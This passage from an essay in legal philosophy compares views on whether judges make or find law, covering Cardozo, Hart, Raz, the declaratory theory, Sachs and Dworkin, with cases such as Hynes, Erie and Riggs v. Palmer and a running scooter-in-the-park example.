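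In practice, a judge can do what Magnaud did, and the judgment stands if nobody overturns it. Cardozo said that judges have "the power, though not the right" to ignore a statute or to go beyond a gap. Judges who do so violate the law, and if they do so wilfully they may face removal or punishment, even though their judgments remain in force. This avoids Kelsen's difficulty with supreme court judges whom nobody can punish, because for Cardozo even an honest judge who oversteps the limits violates the law.

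### A boy on a springboard

Cardozo's opinion in *Hynes v. N.Y.C.R.R. Co.* (1921) shows how he worked in practice. On 8 July 1916, sixteen-year-old Harvey Hynes swam across the Harlem River to the Bronx with two friends. For more than five years, neighbourhood boys had dived there from a plank fixed to the New York Central Railroad's bulkhead, the wall at the edge of its land, and nobody had objected. The last seven and a half feet of the plank hung over public water. Hynes was standing at the end, ready to dive, when a crossarm carrying high-tension wires fell from one of the railroad's poles. The wires struck him and threw him into the river, and he died. His mother sued.

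The railroad had to take reasonable care that its wires did not injure swimmers or others in the public waterway, but it owed trespassers only a duty not to injure them wilfully or wantonly. The lower courts ruled against Hynes's mother, reasoning that he was a trespasser because the plank was attached to the railroad's land and so counted as part of it.

Cardozo tested this reasoning by changing the facts. If the lower courts were right, the railroad would have owed a duty of care to a boy who leaned against the plank with his feet on the ground, but not to one who climbed onto it. If a falling wire killed two boys, one sitting on a tree branch and the other lying under it, only the second boy's family could sue. He also pointed out that the plank had not caused the accident, since the wires would have killed Hynes if he had been swimming underneath. The case might have been different if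 the plank had broken under his weight.

Lawmakers and courts had framed each rule for a place that was plainly public or plainly private, but Hynes stood in a place that was both. Cardozo wrote that the law "must say" which rule governed him, and thought that considerations of "analogy, of convenience, of policy, and of justice" favoured the rule for swimmers. The majority ordered a new trial, with three of the seven judges dissenting.

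The change in the law was small. Landowners still owed ordinary trespassers very little, and the railroad would not have been liable if the danger had come from using the plank. But after the decision, an owner whose structure projected over public water knew that a swimmer did not necessarily lose the protection of the law by standing on it. Cardozo cited the case in his lectures, where he described how logic and the sense of justice correct each other.

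Whether *Hynes* involved a gap is less certain. Part of the opinion reads as if Cardozo were discovering the law. "The truth", he wrote, was that Hynes had been enjoying the public waters from his first plunge until his death. If so, the rule for swimmers had covered him all along and the lower courts had made a mistake. But Cardozo also appealed to policy and convenience, which suggests that the court had to choose. The dissents do not settle the question, just as the courts' disagreement did not settle it in *Garner v Burr*. *Hynes* therefore illustrates well how a judge fills a gap, but it does not prove that gaps exist.

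### Hart on discretion

Hart supported this view without relying on a judge's recollections. In his 1958 essay "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", he distinguished a rule's core of settled cases from a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable ones, such as an electric toy car under a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart thought judges have discretion in the penumbra.

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart expected judges to consider everyone whom the decision would affect, remain impartial, and look for a general principle that could justify the result, rather than decide arbitrarily. In the book's postscript, published posthumously in 1994, he added that judges usually proceed by analogy, so that new law fits principles already present in the old. But those principles may conflict, and when they don't settle the case, the judge has to choose as a conscientious legislator would. Hart,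 like Holmes, called this power interstitial. It extends only to the case at hand, and a judge cannot use it to introduce a large reform or a new code.

### Raz on making and applying law at once

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who studied under Hart, thought it a mistake to sort judges' decisions into those that apply law and those that make it. In "Law and Value in Adjudication", a chapter of *The Authority of Law* (1979), he called a dispute "regulated" if the law provides a solution and "unregulated" if it leaves a gap. Plenty of law applies even in an unregulated dispute. The court in *Hynes* applied existing law about the public's right to use the river and the care the railroad owed to swimmers. If there was a gap, it concerned only how those rules affected a boy standing on a plank. On Raz's account, the court's decision both applied and made law.

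Raz also showed how judges can change an existing rule without a legislature's freedom. In the trust property example, a later court that lets a recipient keep what she has already pledged for a loan adds an exception to the rule. Raz thought that courts may distinguish a precedent in this way if they meet two requirements. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the order in the earlier case. The exception for pledged property meets both, because it only adds a condition to the old rule and the first recipient had not pledged anything. A legislature could enact a rule that recipients may keep whatever they like, but a court could not adopt it by distinguishing the precedent, because it meets neither requirement.

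Judicial lawmaking is also piecemeal. A court can seldom revise all the surrounding law when it decides a case, so a rule that is better in itself may conflict with existing rules. Raz thought this explained why judges rely so heavily on analogy. Analogy helps a new rule serve the same purposes as the rules around it, but it does not reveal what the law on the point already was.

Judges are also less free than legislators in their reasons. A parliament may pass a statute for almost any reason and need not give one. In a later essay, "The Inner Logic of the Law", Raz argued that judges often have "directed powers", which the law confers together with a duty to use them for certain ends. Bray (2025) writes in *The Concept of the Common Law* that common-law judges must give reasons and show that their judgment is consistent with earlier ones, and that no single judge can state the common law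 with final authority.

Raz recognised fewer gaps than Cardozo. He accepted that vague rules and unresolved conflicts between rules leave gaps, but thought that the law's silence alone does not. His view of silence is close to Kelsen's, and Bulygin's reply to Kelsen applies to it too.

### How far this differs from Kelsen's view

Suppose a judge upholds the £50 penalty against the driver who took her car across the grass. Kelsen would say the judge has created an individual norm, while Cardozo would say the case leaves the law unchanged. They can both be right, because Kelsen is talking about case-specific lawmaking and Cardozo about general lawmaking.

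Other differences are substantive. Cardozo thought that gaps exist, while Kelsen called them a fiction. They also disagreed about what guides a judge who has to choose. Kelsen thought that no choice within the frame is legally more correct than another. Cardozo thought that the judge has a duty to choose by the standards of the community, and can therefore choose badly. Kelsen could accept this where the legal order contains a norm imposing such a duty, as the Swiss Code does, but he would not accept that judges have this legal duty simply because they are judges.

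Cardozo also rejected Gray's view that the law is whatever the judges declare and that statutes are only a source of it. He argued that this was a bad definition because it made law disappear. If a statute is not law until a court construes it, and a past decision is not law because a court may overrule it, then people who obey rules every day are not obeying any law.

### The scooter in the park

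On this view, the judge who rules on the scooter makes law. The ruling decides what "vehicle" means for every scooter rider in the town, and nothing in the existing law required that answer. If the bylaw had named electric scooters, the same judge could have upheld the same penalty without making law.

Cardozo's methods give the judge a way to proceed. Suppose earlier courts had treated mopeds as vehicles but not bicycles. Logic then supports either answer, since a scooter has a motor like a moped and is as light as a bicycle. History might help if records showed that the council had been worried about exhaust fumes. The habits of people in the park are some evidence of what they regard as reasonable use. If none of this settles the matter, the judge has to weigh the safety of walkers against the convenience of riders. The judge could then allow or exclude scooters, but would have to leave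 it to the council to introduce a speed limit of eight miles an hour and a licence fee of £12.

The warden also had to choose a reading, and Hart would say the warden had discretion. But no later warden or court has to follow that choice, so the warden did not make general law, and neither did the rider.

### Finding the edge of a gap

Nobody can say exactly where settled law ends. Cardozo admitted that he could not define the limits precisely and thought that judges learned them through practice. A critic may reply that limits only judges can detect do little to constrain them, because a judge who wants to change the law need only announce that there is a gap.

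The boundary between clear cases and gaps is vague, but this is not a serious problem, because some cases are still clear, just as some tyres are clearly bald. A judge who ruled that a family car is not a "vehicle" would be misapplying the bylaw, wherever its unclear cases begin. Judges could also invent gaps. Appeals and published reasons reduce this danger, except in a final court whose members agree with one another.

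Overruled precedents are a bigger difficulty, because they involve no gap. Cardozo described a complete reversal in the law of business competition. Fifty years earlier, he thought, courts would have said that a man could generally run his business in order to cause loss to someone else, but by 1921 most judges would have said that he could not, unless he had a reasonable excuse. Cardozo also wanted the courts to reconsider a rule about sureties, who guarantee other people's debts. If a creditor agreed to give the debtor even one extra day without asking the surety, the surety was free of the debt. Cardozo thought the rule absurd where the delay had done no harm, but it was clear.

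A court that abandons a clear rule is not filling a gap, so the "only" in Holmes's remark is too strong for any court that can overrule precedents. It would be more accurate to say that judges make general law when they fill a gap or use a recognised power to change a precedent. On this version, most cases still involve no lawmaking, as Cardozo wanted, and judges still cannot rewrite a statute. But it gives judges more room to make law than Holmes's remark suggests. Cardozo conceded that changes made case by case had transformed the common law over the centuries.

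### Unelected lawmakers

Politicians often object that judges should not make law. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why they legislate 'from the bench'* describes how President George W. Bush, when he nominated John Roberts as chief justice in 2005, insisted that Roberts would not "legislate from the bench". Justice Antonin Scalia had complained that the common-law tradition lets judges reach the result they like and then look for cases to support it. Lindley (2025) raises the difficulty that the US Constitution gives judges life tenure on the premise that they would find law, so the case for that protection becomes unclear if they routinely make it.

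This argument is about what judges ought to do, and it cannot show that the law always gives them an answer. If the bylaw doesn't settle whether it covers scooters, a judge who has to decide the rider's case must choose. A legal system could limit the consequences of that choice by giving the ruling no force in later cases, or it could send the question back to the legislature. Hart considered such referrals in his postscript and thought that some judicial lawmaking was acceptable to avoid them. He added that legislatures routinely delegate limited lawmaking powers to the executive, and that they can reverse a judge's ruling by statute.

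That reply works well for the park, since the council can amend its bylaw if it dislikes the judge's reading, but badly for constitutional law, where a legislature cannot overturn a ruling by ordinary statute. The democratic objection is therefore strongest in constitutional law, where Cardozo thought judges had their greatest freedom.

His own defence was that somebody must have the power to interpret the community's standards, and that constitutional custom has given it to judges. He did not claim that judges were wiser about those standards than other people. This explains who has the power but does little to justify giving them life tenure. The settled cases provide a better justification, because if most cases have only one reasonable outcome, judges need protection from anyone who wants a different one.

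### Whether Cardozo described law or only judging

Cardozo relied heavily on introspection, and a judge's impressions may be wrong. Patterson read the four methods mainly as a description of how Cardozo, and perhaps his colleagues, worked, not as norms of decision. The methods also overlap, since morality, which belongs to the fourth, is partly a matter of custom, which belongs to the third. More importantly, a judge who feels free to choose may have overlooked the consideration that settles the case. Another may feel bound by law while following a prejudice, as Cardozo recognised when he wrote about the influence of unconscious likes and dislikes.

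Cardozo's remarks about what law is do not help much. In a 1932 address that Patterson quotes, he said that he would call principles and customs law if they were established enough for people to predict with reasonable certainty that courts would back them. This helps a lawyer advising a client but is of little use to a judge of the highest court, who would have to find the law by predicting her own decision. Hart made much the same objection to theories that define law as a prediction of what courts will do.

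Hart and Raz give the view a stronger basis because neither relies on what judging feels like. For them, a case is unsettled if the legal sources do not require either answer, whether or not the judge notices. The view therefore depends on a theory of what counts as a legal source. Someone who thinks the law includes more than its recognised sources, such as the moral principles that best justify them, will find fewer gaps or none.

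*Finding Law* challenges this view differently. It accepts that judges sometimes cannot find an answer, but argues that an uncertain case forces a judge to make a decision, not to make law. The decision may bind the parties, or the courts of one region, while the underlying law stays the same. This is convincing where a judgment binds only the parties. It is less convincing for the scooter, because lower courts have to follow the judge's ruling. If the judge excludes scooters, riders who were never in court can no longer persuade those courts that the bylaw lets them in. The underlying law could remain unchanged only in the sense that a higher court might later read the bylaw differently.

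## Declaratory theories, on which judges find law and do not make it

On the declaratory theory, the law already exists when a case reaches court, and the judgment only declares it. English lawyers had long held this view before Holmes and Cardozo, who thought that judges make a little law. The theory is mainly about the common law, the body of rules on matters such as contracts, property and accidents that English and American courts apply without needing a statute.

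### The custom of the realm

Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice, gave an early version of the declaratory theory in his *History of the Common Law*, published posthumously in 1713. In a passage that *Finding Law* quotes, Hale wrote that a court's decision binds "as a Law between the Parties" but that courts "do not make a Law properly so called", which only the king and Parliament could do. For anyone other than the parties, the decision was evidence of what the law was. It was better evidence than a private person's opinion, because judges were learned and had sworn to follow the law, and better still if earlier decisions agreed with it. So Hale denied that judges make general law, but he could have accepted Kelsen's claim that a judgment creates an individual norm.

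Much of the law that judges declared was custom. Hale thought it hopeless to trace each rule to the Saxons, Danes or Normans. He also thought it unnecessary, because a rule was binding in England if the English had accepted it. He compared English law to the Thames, which keeps its name as other streams flow into it. He also suspected that some common-law rules had begun as statutes whose records were lost.

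William Blackstone, Oxford's first professor of English law, gave the theory its standard form. He wrote in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that the only way to prove that a maxim belongs to the common law is to show that people have always observed it. One example is the rule that when the second of three brothers dies, the eldest inherits from him and the youngest gets nothing. Blackstone called judges the "living oracles" of such customs, which they learn through long study and from their predecessors' decisions. They swear to decide by the known laws and customs of the land, and are "not delegated to pronounce a new law". His claim is therefore about authority as well as knowledge, since it denies judges the power to impose a new rule even if the rule is excellent.

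The theory suited the courts of Hale's time. According to a passage from the legal philosopher Gerald Postema in *Finding Law*, historians widely agree that English courts had no firm doctrine of binding precedent before the eighteenth century. Bray adds that common-law courts used to wait for a series of cases before they treated a point as settled. Waiting makes sense if decisions are evidence of the law, since ten judges who agree about a custom are more reliable than one, whereas if each decision made law, the first should have been enough to settle the point.

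### Overruled decisions and new cases

Blackstone thought that judges should follow precedents unless they were plainly absurd or unjust. When a court rejects such a precedent, he wrote, it declares "not that such a sentence was bad law, but that it was not law". On this view, the earlier judges misreported the custom and the later ones correct the report, but the law itself does not change. The parties to the earlier case remain bound by its result. In the trust property example, the first recipient would not get the property back merely because a later court rejected the ruling against her.

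Blackstone could therefore explain the overruling of clear precedents, which Cardozo's view had difficulty explaining. Bray quotes Justice Harlan Stone of the US Supreme Court, who saw that the declaratory view can even encourage reform, because a judge who believes that the law lies behind the cases can regard it as "something better than its bad precedents".

Some overruled decisions were correct at the time. In Cardozo's example of business competition, the earlier courts may have reported the custom of their day accurately. If so, a later court that says the old rule was never law is wrong about history. It would be more accurate to say the custom had changed. Bray concedes that judges' statements about what the law used to be are sometimes "manifestly untrue".

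New cases are a separate problem, because no earlier court has declared a rule for them. Hale distinguished three kinds of decision: those where the law gives an express answer, those where the judge deduces an answer from existing law, and those where the judge has no guide but "the common Reason of the Thing". Many cases that seem new can be decided by deduction. *Should the law be certain?* (Mance, 2011) quotes the English judge Lord Esher, who said in 1892 that there was no such thing as judge-made law, only existing law that judges applied to new circumstances. In the first collision between two motor cars, for example, a court could require the drivers to take the same care as coachmen. Esher's view requires only that a rule about careful driving existed before the car, not the idea mocked in a comic verse of 1910, "That there prevailed in Babylon / The law of motor cars".

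Cases in which judges have only reason to guide them are harder to explain. Hale was thinking largely of unclear clauses in deeds and wills, where the judge at least has the words and their context. Blackstone made a more damaging concession when he wrote that a decision turns what was "uncertain, and perhaps indifferent" into a permanent rule. The judge may have found the answer if the point was only uncertain, but if it was indifferent, custom allowed either answer and the rule began with the decision.

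### Bentham, Austin and Reid

Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, thought that judges made law and did it especially badly. In *Truth versus Ashhurst*, written in 1792 to attack a judge's speech to a grand jury, he compared judges to a man who trains his dog by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. People subject to judge-made law likewise learn of a rule when a court punishes them for breaking it.

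A declaratory theorist could reply that the rule was there all along for anyone who studied the cases. Bentham's answer was that anyone who fancies himself able can extract a law from the cases, "by each man, perhaps a different law". If ten competent lawyers extract ten rules from the same decisions, it is hard to maintain that one of them is the custom of the realm. This objection is serious wherever lawyers disagree that much, but on many points they do not. For example, no competent lawyer of Blackstone's time doubted which brother inherited.

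John Austin, who developed Bentham's legal theory, held that law consists of a sovereign's commands, so every law must have a maker. He called it a "childish fiction" that the common law is not made by judges but is "a miraculous something made by nobody". Lord Reid, a judge of Britain's highest court, mocked the declaratory theory in his 1972 lecture "The Judge as Law Maker" as a fairy tale in which the common law lies hidden in Aladdin's cave and each new judge learns the password.

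Lord Reid was a judge, so it matters that he didn't recognise his job in the theory's description. But he and Austin were both ridiculing an extreme version, on which the common law is complete and has never changed. Hale, who compared the common law to a river fed by tributaries, did not believe that. Mance, himself a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explains the theory's appeal less mockingly, as a "useful protective device" that spared judges questions about their right to make law. That may be why judges liked the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

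### *Erie* and the need for a sovereign

In the United States, the dispute affected whether federal courts had to follow state courts' decisions. In *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), the Supreme Court let federal judges decide questions of general commercial law for themselves, even if the relevant state's courts had decided them differently. This was reasonable if state and federal judges were trying to find the same body of law.

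Holmes thought there was no common law independent of a sovereign for judges to find. In his *Jensen* dissent, he wrote that the common law was not a "brooding omnipresence in the sky" but the voice of some identifiable sovereign. He repeated the argument in a 1928 dissent, saying that law "does not exist without some definite authority behind it".

Ten years later, the Court adopted this reasoning in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. A train had injured Tompkins in Pennsylvania. Much as in *Hynes*, the outcome depended partly on whether he had been trespassing on the railroad's land. Justice Louis Brandeis argued that any law governing the accident must come from a sovereign. Since Congress had not legislated on the matter, the sovereign was Pennsylvania, which could make law through its legislature or its highest court. A federal judge who instead followed a "general" common law was therefore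 disregarding Pennsylvania's law.

In *Finding Law*, the American law professor Stephen Sachs makes two objections to this argument. First, few philosophers now accept Austin's theory that all law is command. Hart objected that a sovereign's orders can count as law only if people already accept a rule that makes them law, and nobody commanded that rule. Second, Holmes thought that a state gives its highest court the power to make law simply by creating the court, which is doubtful. Massachusetts adopted its constitution in 1780, well before lawyers generally accepted that judges make law. A state might instead tell its judges to follow a common law that it shares with its neighbours. Georgia's Supreme Court held in 2017 that there is one common law, which wise judges can discern.

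Sachs adds that the *Erie* rule itself requires federal judges to find law. When a state's courts have not ruled on a point of state law, a federal judge must work out how the state's highest court would decide it, and has no power to invent an answer. This shows that judges can apply a standard they have no authority to change. But it does not refute Holmes, who could say that the federal judge is predicting what law the state's highest court would make.

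*Erie* is therefore a weak argument about the nature of law, though its rule may still be good. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Steven Walt, whom Sachs discusses, argue that a theory of law cannot settle which courts should defer to which. Even if all judges find law, a federal system might give state courts final authority over what the law is.

### Sachs on rules that nobody made

Austin thought that a law made by nobody would be a miracle. Sachs replies that people every day follow rules that nobody made. No authority enacted English grammar or table manners, yet a copy editor or an etiquette columnist can be right or wrong about them. Suppose a statute provides that a single hand of five-card poker will decide a tied local election. If the candidates dispute whether three of a kind beats two pair, an official may have to decide, but the rules of poker, which no legislature wrote,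 determine whether the official's answer is right.

A habit is a custom only if the people who follow it also believe they ought to, as Kelsen required. Even if every milkman watered his milk, there would be no rule that milkmen should. English grammar is a custom in this sense, because speakers correct one another's mistakes and accept correction.

An obvious objection is that modern societies are too diverse, and their law too technical, for custom to supply the rules. Ordinary people have no customs about the rule against perpetuities, for example, which limits how far into the future an owner can control property. Sachs answers that the relevant custom is the legal profession's, and that other people rely on lawyers for it, just as people who cannot tell an elm from a beech rely on botanists. Professional custom is narrower than Blackstone's custom of the realm, but the idea has a long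 history. Mance recounts that in 1607 Chief Justice Edward Coke told James I that a king's natural reason, however excellent, did not equip him to decide cases, because the law required long study.

The theory must also explain how custom changes if judges cannot change it. Sachs compares legal change to a change in spelling. Some American was the first to drop the "u" from "behaviour", perhaps by mistake, and the new spelling eventually became standard, although nobody had authority to alter it. Likewise, the editor of *Vogue* can bring skinny ties into fashion if enough people copy her, but no rule gives her the power to decree it. On this account, an influential judge can start a change in the law, but it is complete only when the profession accepts it.

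This comparison works better for an eighteenth-century judge than for a modern one. People may ignore the editor of *Vogue*, but a trial judge has a duty to follow the appeal court's latest ruling, whether or not anyone else has accepted it. So Sachs needs a further argument to show that binding rulings do not make law.

Sachs distinguishes settling a question from settling it correctly. A driver who loses a traffic case may be unable to argue in a later case that the light was green, but the ruling does not change what colour the light was. Courts can settle questions of law in the same way. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, can bind trial judges in Maryland, but not those in Delaware, to its reading of the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, even though the same ban applies in both states. Sachs concludes that the Maryland judges must treat the reading as if it were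 law, but that the reading has not changed the Constitution. Similarly, an American court applying Japanese law may get it wrong and bind the parties to the mistake without changing the law of Japan.

Sachs distinguishes finding law from making it by what the decision-maker is trying to do. A judge's ruling can be mistaken because the judge is trying to match a standard that already exists, whereas a new statute may be foolish but cannot be mistaken about the rule it creates. If the most accurate reading of the law requires courts to weigh seven factors, a judge whose job is to find the law could not cut the list to three to save time, although a judge with legislative power could.

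Sachs claims only that a legal system could work this way, not that the English or American system does. His claim is enough to answer Austin, who thought the idea absurd, but it does not contradict Lord Reid if the judges of Reid's court had acquired a power to make law.

### Beever and other recent defenders

In "The Declaratory Theory of Law" (2013), Allan Beever argued that critics had misread the theory. Many of them assumed that "law" meant only statutes and decided cases, which made it plainly false that judges always found their answers in the law. Kennedy (2017) explains in *Declaring Crimes* that Beever argued the theory makes sense, and fits what judges do today, if "law" covers more than that. According to *Finding Law*, Beever said the theory's past defenders counted natural law, moral principles that hold whatever anyone has enacted, as part of the common law. On this view,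 a judge who relied on such a principle without any precedent would still be finding law.

Blackstone's text gives Beever some support. Blackstone repeated the lawyers' saying that "what is not reason is not law", and thought judges had even better grounds for rejecting a precedent contrary to divine law. But in the same passage he explained that an overruled decision was "not law" because it was not the established custom of the realm. He seems to have assumed that reason and custom would seldom conflict, so he had little need to choose between them.

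Beever's reading makes the theory harder to ridicule, but it requires assuming more than Sachs does. In *Rehabilitating the Declaratory Theory of the Common Law* (2014), Zamulinski describes an imaginary legal system in which judges could literally discover the law, and his argument relies on their ability to recognise moral truths. Even if judges have that ability, morality may not be detailed enough to decide the cases before them. It may settle that a murderer should not inherit from his victim, but probably not whether a creditor has five or six years to sue.

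Recent restatements of the theory differ in how much judicial lawmaking they concede. Bray (2025) accepts that judges create the common law, but says they do so while acting as if they were discovering it. Large changes are difficult because judges must present each ruling as already contained in earlier cases. Bray also quotes the legal philosopher John Finnis, who denies that the theory was ever meant as a history of English law and calls it "a statement of the judge's vocation and responsibility". On these accounts, judges ought to act as finders of law, even if they sometimes make it.

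Other scholars still hold that judges literally find law. Lindley observes in *Interpretive Lawmaking* that recent work defends the view that judges can find law in written texts as well as in unwritten custom. Sachs, with William Baude and Jud Campbell, has also applied the idea of general law to the US Constitution. The abstract of their article, in Legal History Blog's *Baude, Campbell and Sachs on "General Law" and the 14th Amendment* (2023), presents general law as a way of reading the Fourteenth Amendment that is new to modern lawyers but was familiar to its drafters.

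### When there is no custom to find

All these defences are most convincing when there is something for a judge to find, and they are harder to sustain when no custom exists on the question. Scotland's criminal courts provide an extreme example. From the late eighteenth century, the High Court of Justiciary asserted a "declaratory power" to punish any obviously criminal act, even if no statute prohibited it and nobody had ever been prosecuted for it. At a sedition trial in 1794, the judges said they could punish whatever was a crime "on the principles of sound reason and morality". Henry Cockburn, a Scottish lawyer and reformer, wrote in 1846 that anyone who asked where in Europe a court had such a power would seem to be posing a riddle.

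Kennedy argues that the power to declare new crimes made sense to people at the time. Scottish philosophers based justice on the common moral sentiments of mankind, distinguished it from expediency, and thought courts were competent to judge only justice. A judge who declared a new crime was therefore thought to be reporting a shared moral judgment, not choosing a useful policy.

This fits Beever's broad sense of "law", but it does not show that the crime already existed. People can agree that an act is wrong without agreeing that the state should punish it. Most people think it wrong to lie to a friend, but few would make it a crime. Somebody has to decide which wrongs become crimes and how severely to punish them, and in these cases the court decided. In 2013 Scotland's most senior judge, Lord Gill, suggested that it was time to end this power.

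Sachs needs no moral custom to deal with such cases, since he denies that a judge makes law by deciding an open question. People say that juries "find" facts rather than make them, even when the question is as uncertain as how much money would compensate for pain. Judges who disagree about whether a person's fear was "reasonable" may still agree on what the word means. On this view, they disagree only about how it applies.

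Yet a court can be right or wrong about the traffic light because the light had a colour before the court ruled. If the law does not settle a question, a ruling cannot be right or wrong about what the law already was. Suppose a court must decide for the first time which of two neighbours owns a meteorite that landed on their boundary, and neither existing rules nor the customs of lawyers favour either of them. The court rules that the one who found it keeps it, and lower courts have to follow. Sachs can say that the underlying law is unchanged, but that law did not settle who owned the meteorite, so the rule that the finder keeps it came from the judge.

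His best reply is that nobody knows for certain which questions the law leaves unsettled. Lawyers sometimes discover an old statute or a forgotten line of authority that settles a point everyone thought was open. A court that learns of it has a legal reason to change its mind, which would be puzzling if its earlier ruling had become the law. Judges therefore have good reason to treat their rulings as provisional, and people may not know whether a given ruling found law or made it. But this uncertainty does not mean that judges never make law.

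The remaining disagreement is partly about words. The meteorite ruling is general lawmaking, whether lawyers call the result "law" or "precedent". Sachs prefers to reserve "law" for the standard behind the precedents, and he admits having no general theory of who makes law. The line is hard to draw, because one could also say that Congress only produces pieces of paper that the Constitution requires people to respect.

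### The scooter in the park

These theories are harder to apply to the bylaw than to the common law, because a council made the bylaw. Blackstone's *Of the Laws of England* divides English law into unwritten law, which includes general customs, and written law, which consists of statutes. A custom gets its content from what people now accept, whereas the bylaw consists of words that the council adopted on a particular day. If lawyers' habits conflict with those words, the judge has to follow the words.

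Custom can still help, because the meaning of words is customary. Sachs mentions a case in Maine in which about five million dollars depended on a missing comma in a statute. The judges had to decide whether to apply the rule about commas, but they did not invent it. If English speakers had a settled practice of calling scooters vehicles, the judge in the park case could find that practice and apply it. Some ways of reading statutes are also customary. According to Law & Liberty's *Why You Can't Understand the Constitution Without the Common Law*, Blackstone told interpreters to look first at the text, then its authors' intention, and then further factors.

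But the example assumes that all of this leaves open whether a scooter is a vehicle. English speakers disagree, and the council never considered scooters. A judge in the classical tradition would still declare that "vehicle" had always included scooters or had never included them, and on the assumed facts either declaration would be false.

Sachs could describe the case more accurately, because on his account the judge's reading only stands in for the bylaw. Suppose council minutes later show that the members agreed to keep scooters out. A higher court that had allowed scooters could then correct its ruling as a mistake, without claiming any power to amend the bylaw. Until such a correction, however, the judge has made general law for the riders who come before the lower courts, even if under the system's official doctrine the judge only found it.

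On either version of the theory, the warden made no law beyond the order and the penalty notice that bind this rider. The rider made none either, but her reading of the sign gains some standing because Sachs agrees with Hart that private citizens can interpret a rule just as judges do. So if the law does have an answer, she may be right about it and still have to pay the penalty.

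## Dworkin's view that the law already has an answer in hard cases

Neither custom nor any existing rule settles which neighbour owns the meteorite. Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart in the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford in 1969, would have told the judge to look for the answer in the principles behind the existing rules. The law already decides whether finders or landowners get lost rings and buried coins. Dworkin held that the principle that best justifies those rules is also law. If it favours one neighbour, that neighbour had a right to the meteorite before anyone sued.

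Dworkin called a case hard if no settled rule dictates a decision either way. His right-answer thesis is that even hard cases nearly always have one correct legal answer. He did not think that judges always find this answer, or that anyone could prove it to everybody's satisfaction.

Dworkin stated the link to lawmaking most directly in his last major book. Dyzenhaus (2022) explains in *Dworkin and Unjust Law* that Dworkin came to reject the view that law and morality are two separate systems. He regarded legal rights as political rights that people can enforce in court without further lawmaking. If the winner of a hard case already had such a right, the judge did not need to make law to enforce it.

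### Rules and principles

In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Dworkin objected that Hart had described law as a system of rules and left out principles. A rule either settles a case or has no bearing on it. If a statute requires three witnesses to a will, a will with two is invalid. A principle gives a judge a reason to decide one way, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, the principle against profiting from one's own wrong remains part of the law even though it is outweighed when a trespasser who occupies land openly for long enough becomes its owner.

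Dworkin thought that principles bind judges even when rules give no answer, which leaves judges less discretion than Hart supposed. In his example, a sergeant ordered to take any five men on patrol cannot choose wrongly, but a sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men must use judgment and may get it wrong. Dworkin thought a judge in a hard case is like the second sergeant, because the law already has an answer and the judge must use judgment to find it.

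### A murderer's inheritance

His main example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. In 1880 Francis Palmer made a will that left small legacies to his daughters, Mrs Riggs and Mrs Preston, and most of the rest to his grandson Elmer. Palmer remarried in 1882, and Elmer, who was sixteen, poisoned his grandfather for fear that he would change the will. The daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for an heir who murdered the testator.

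The daughters lost at first. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the New York Supreme Court suggested that the case might prompt lawmakers to bar murderers from inheriting. But the legislature had not yet done so, so the court wrote that "we cannot declare it".

The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed that decision. Judge Robert Earl admitted that the statute, read literally, gave Elmer the property, but he argued that the legislators could not have intended this and that all laws are subject to fundamental maxims of the common law, such as "No one shall be permitted to profit by his own fraud". The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* describes the holding as a bedrock principle of New York law that later decisions have cited many hundreds of times.

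Judge John Clinton Gray (not the John Chipman Gray whom Cardozo quoted) dissented because the legislature had listed the ways to revoke or alter a will, and murder by an heir was not among them. He also thought that taking away the inheritance would add a second punishment to the one the criminal law had set.

Dworkin first used the case to show that judges treat principles as law. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he focused on the disagreement between Earl and Gray. They agreed on the facts and the statute's wording, and neither wrote that the law had no answer and left the court free to choose. Each thought that the law, properly understood, already required his result. If Earl was correct, Elmer never had a right to the estate, so the court took nothing that was legally his.

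The opinions are weaker evidence than Dworkin suggests, because a judge who has made a choice may still write as if the law required it. A later case supports him better. More than a century after *Riggs*, the Court of Appeals had to decide whether that decision also disinherited a killer's relatives, to whom the victim's own will had left property. Judge Ciparick's opinion for the court held that they could inherit. No rule had covered the relatives, but the court could reason from the principle that people may not profit from their own wrong, and the relatives had done no wrong.

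### Fit and justification

In "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin explained how a judge finds the right answer when principles compete. He imagined a chess tournament with a rule that a player forfeits the game if he "unreasonably" annoys his opponent. The Soviet grandmaster Mikhail Tal had once unnerved Bobby Fischer by smiling at him. The rule doesn't mention smiling, and a referee cannot decide the case on the basis that he personally enjoys gamesmanship. He has to ask what kind of game chess is, and whether it is a contest of intellect that leaves no room for psychological intimidation. If it is, Fischer has a right to the game.

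A judge has to ask the same sort of question about a legal system. A full answer would require a theory that justified the constitution, the statutes and the precedents together, so Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers who could construct one. Real judges can construct such a theory only for the part of the law closest to their case.

*Law's Empire* describes two tests for such a theory. It must fit the settled law, though it can treat some past decisions as mistakes, but not too many. Among the theories that fit well enough, the judge must choose the one that best justifies the law as a matter of political morality. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* illustrates this with a ban on physician-assisted suicide. The US Constitution forbids states to deprive people of liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court had read this as protecting certain intensely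 private choices, such as living with members of one's family. On Dworkin's view, the Court must ask which principle makes the best sense of those decisions. One candidate protects family life, while a broader one protects every choice central to a person's life, which might include how to die.

Dworkin called this approach "law as integrity". By integrity he meant that a government should treat everyone according to one coherent set of principles. Suppose a legislature that was divided over abortion allowed it for women born in even years and banned it for women born in odd years. This compromise might please both sides equally, but Dworkin thought nearly everyone would object, because no principle could justify treating the two groups of women differently.

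Blackstone's judges find the law by reporting what people have always observed, but Hercules works out a theory that perhaps nobody has held before. For this reason, Dworkin thought it unhelpful to ask whether judges find law or invent it, and said that in a sense they do both and neither. Hercules still aims at an answer that can be right or wrong, and he enforces it because he believes the winner was already entitled to it.

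### Two objections to judicial lawmaking

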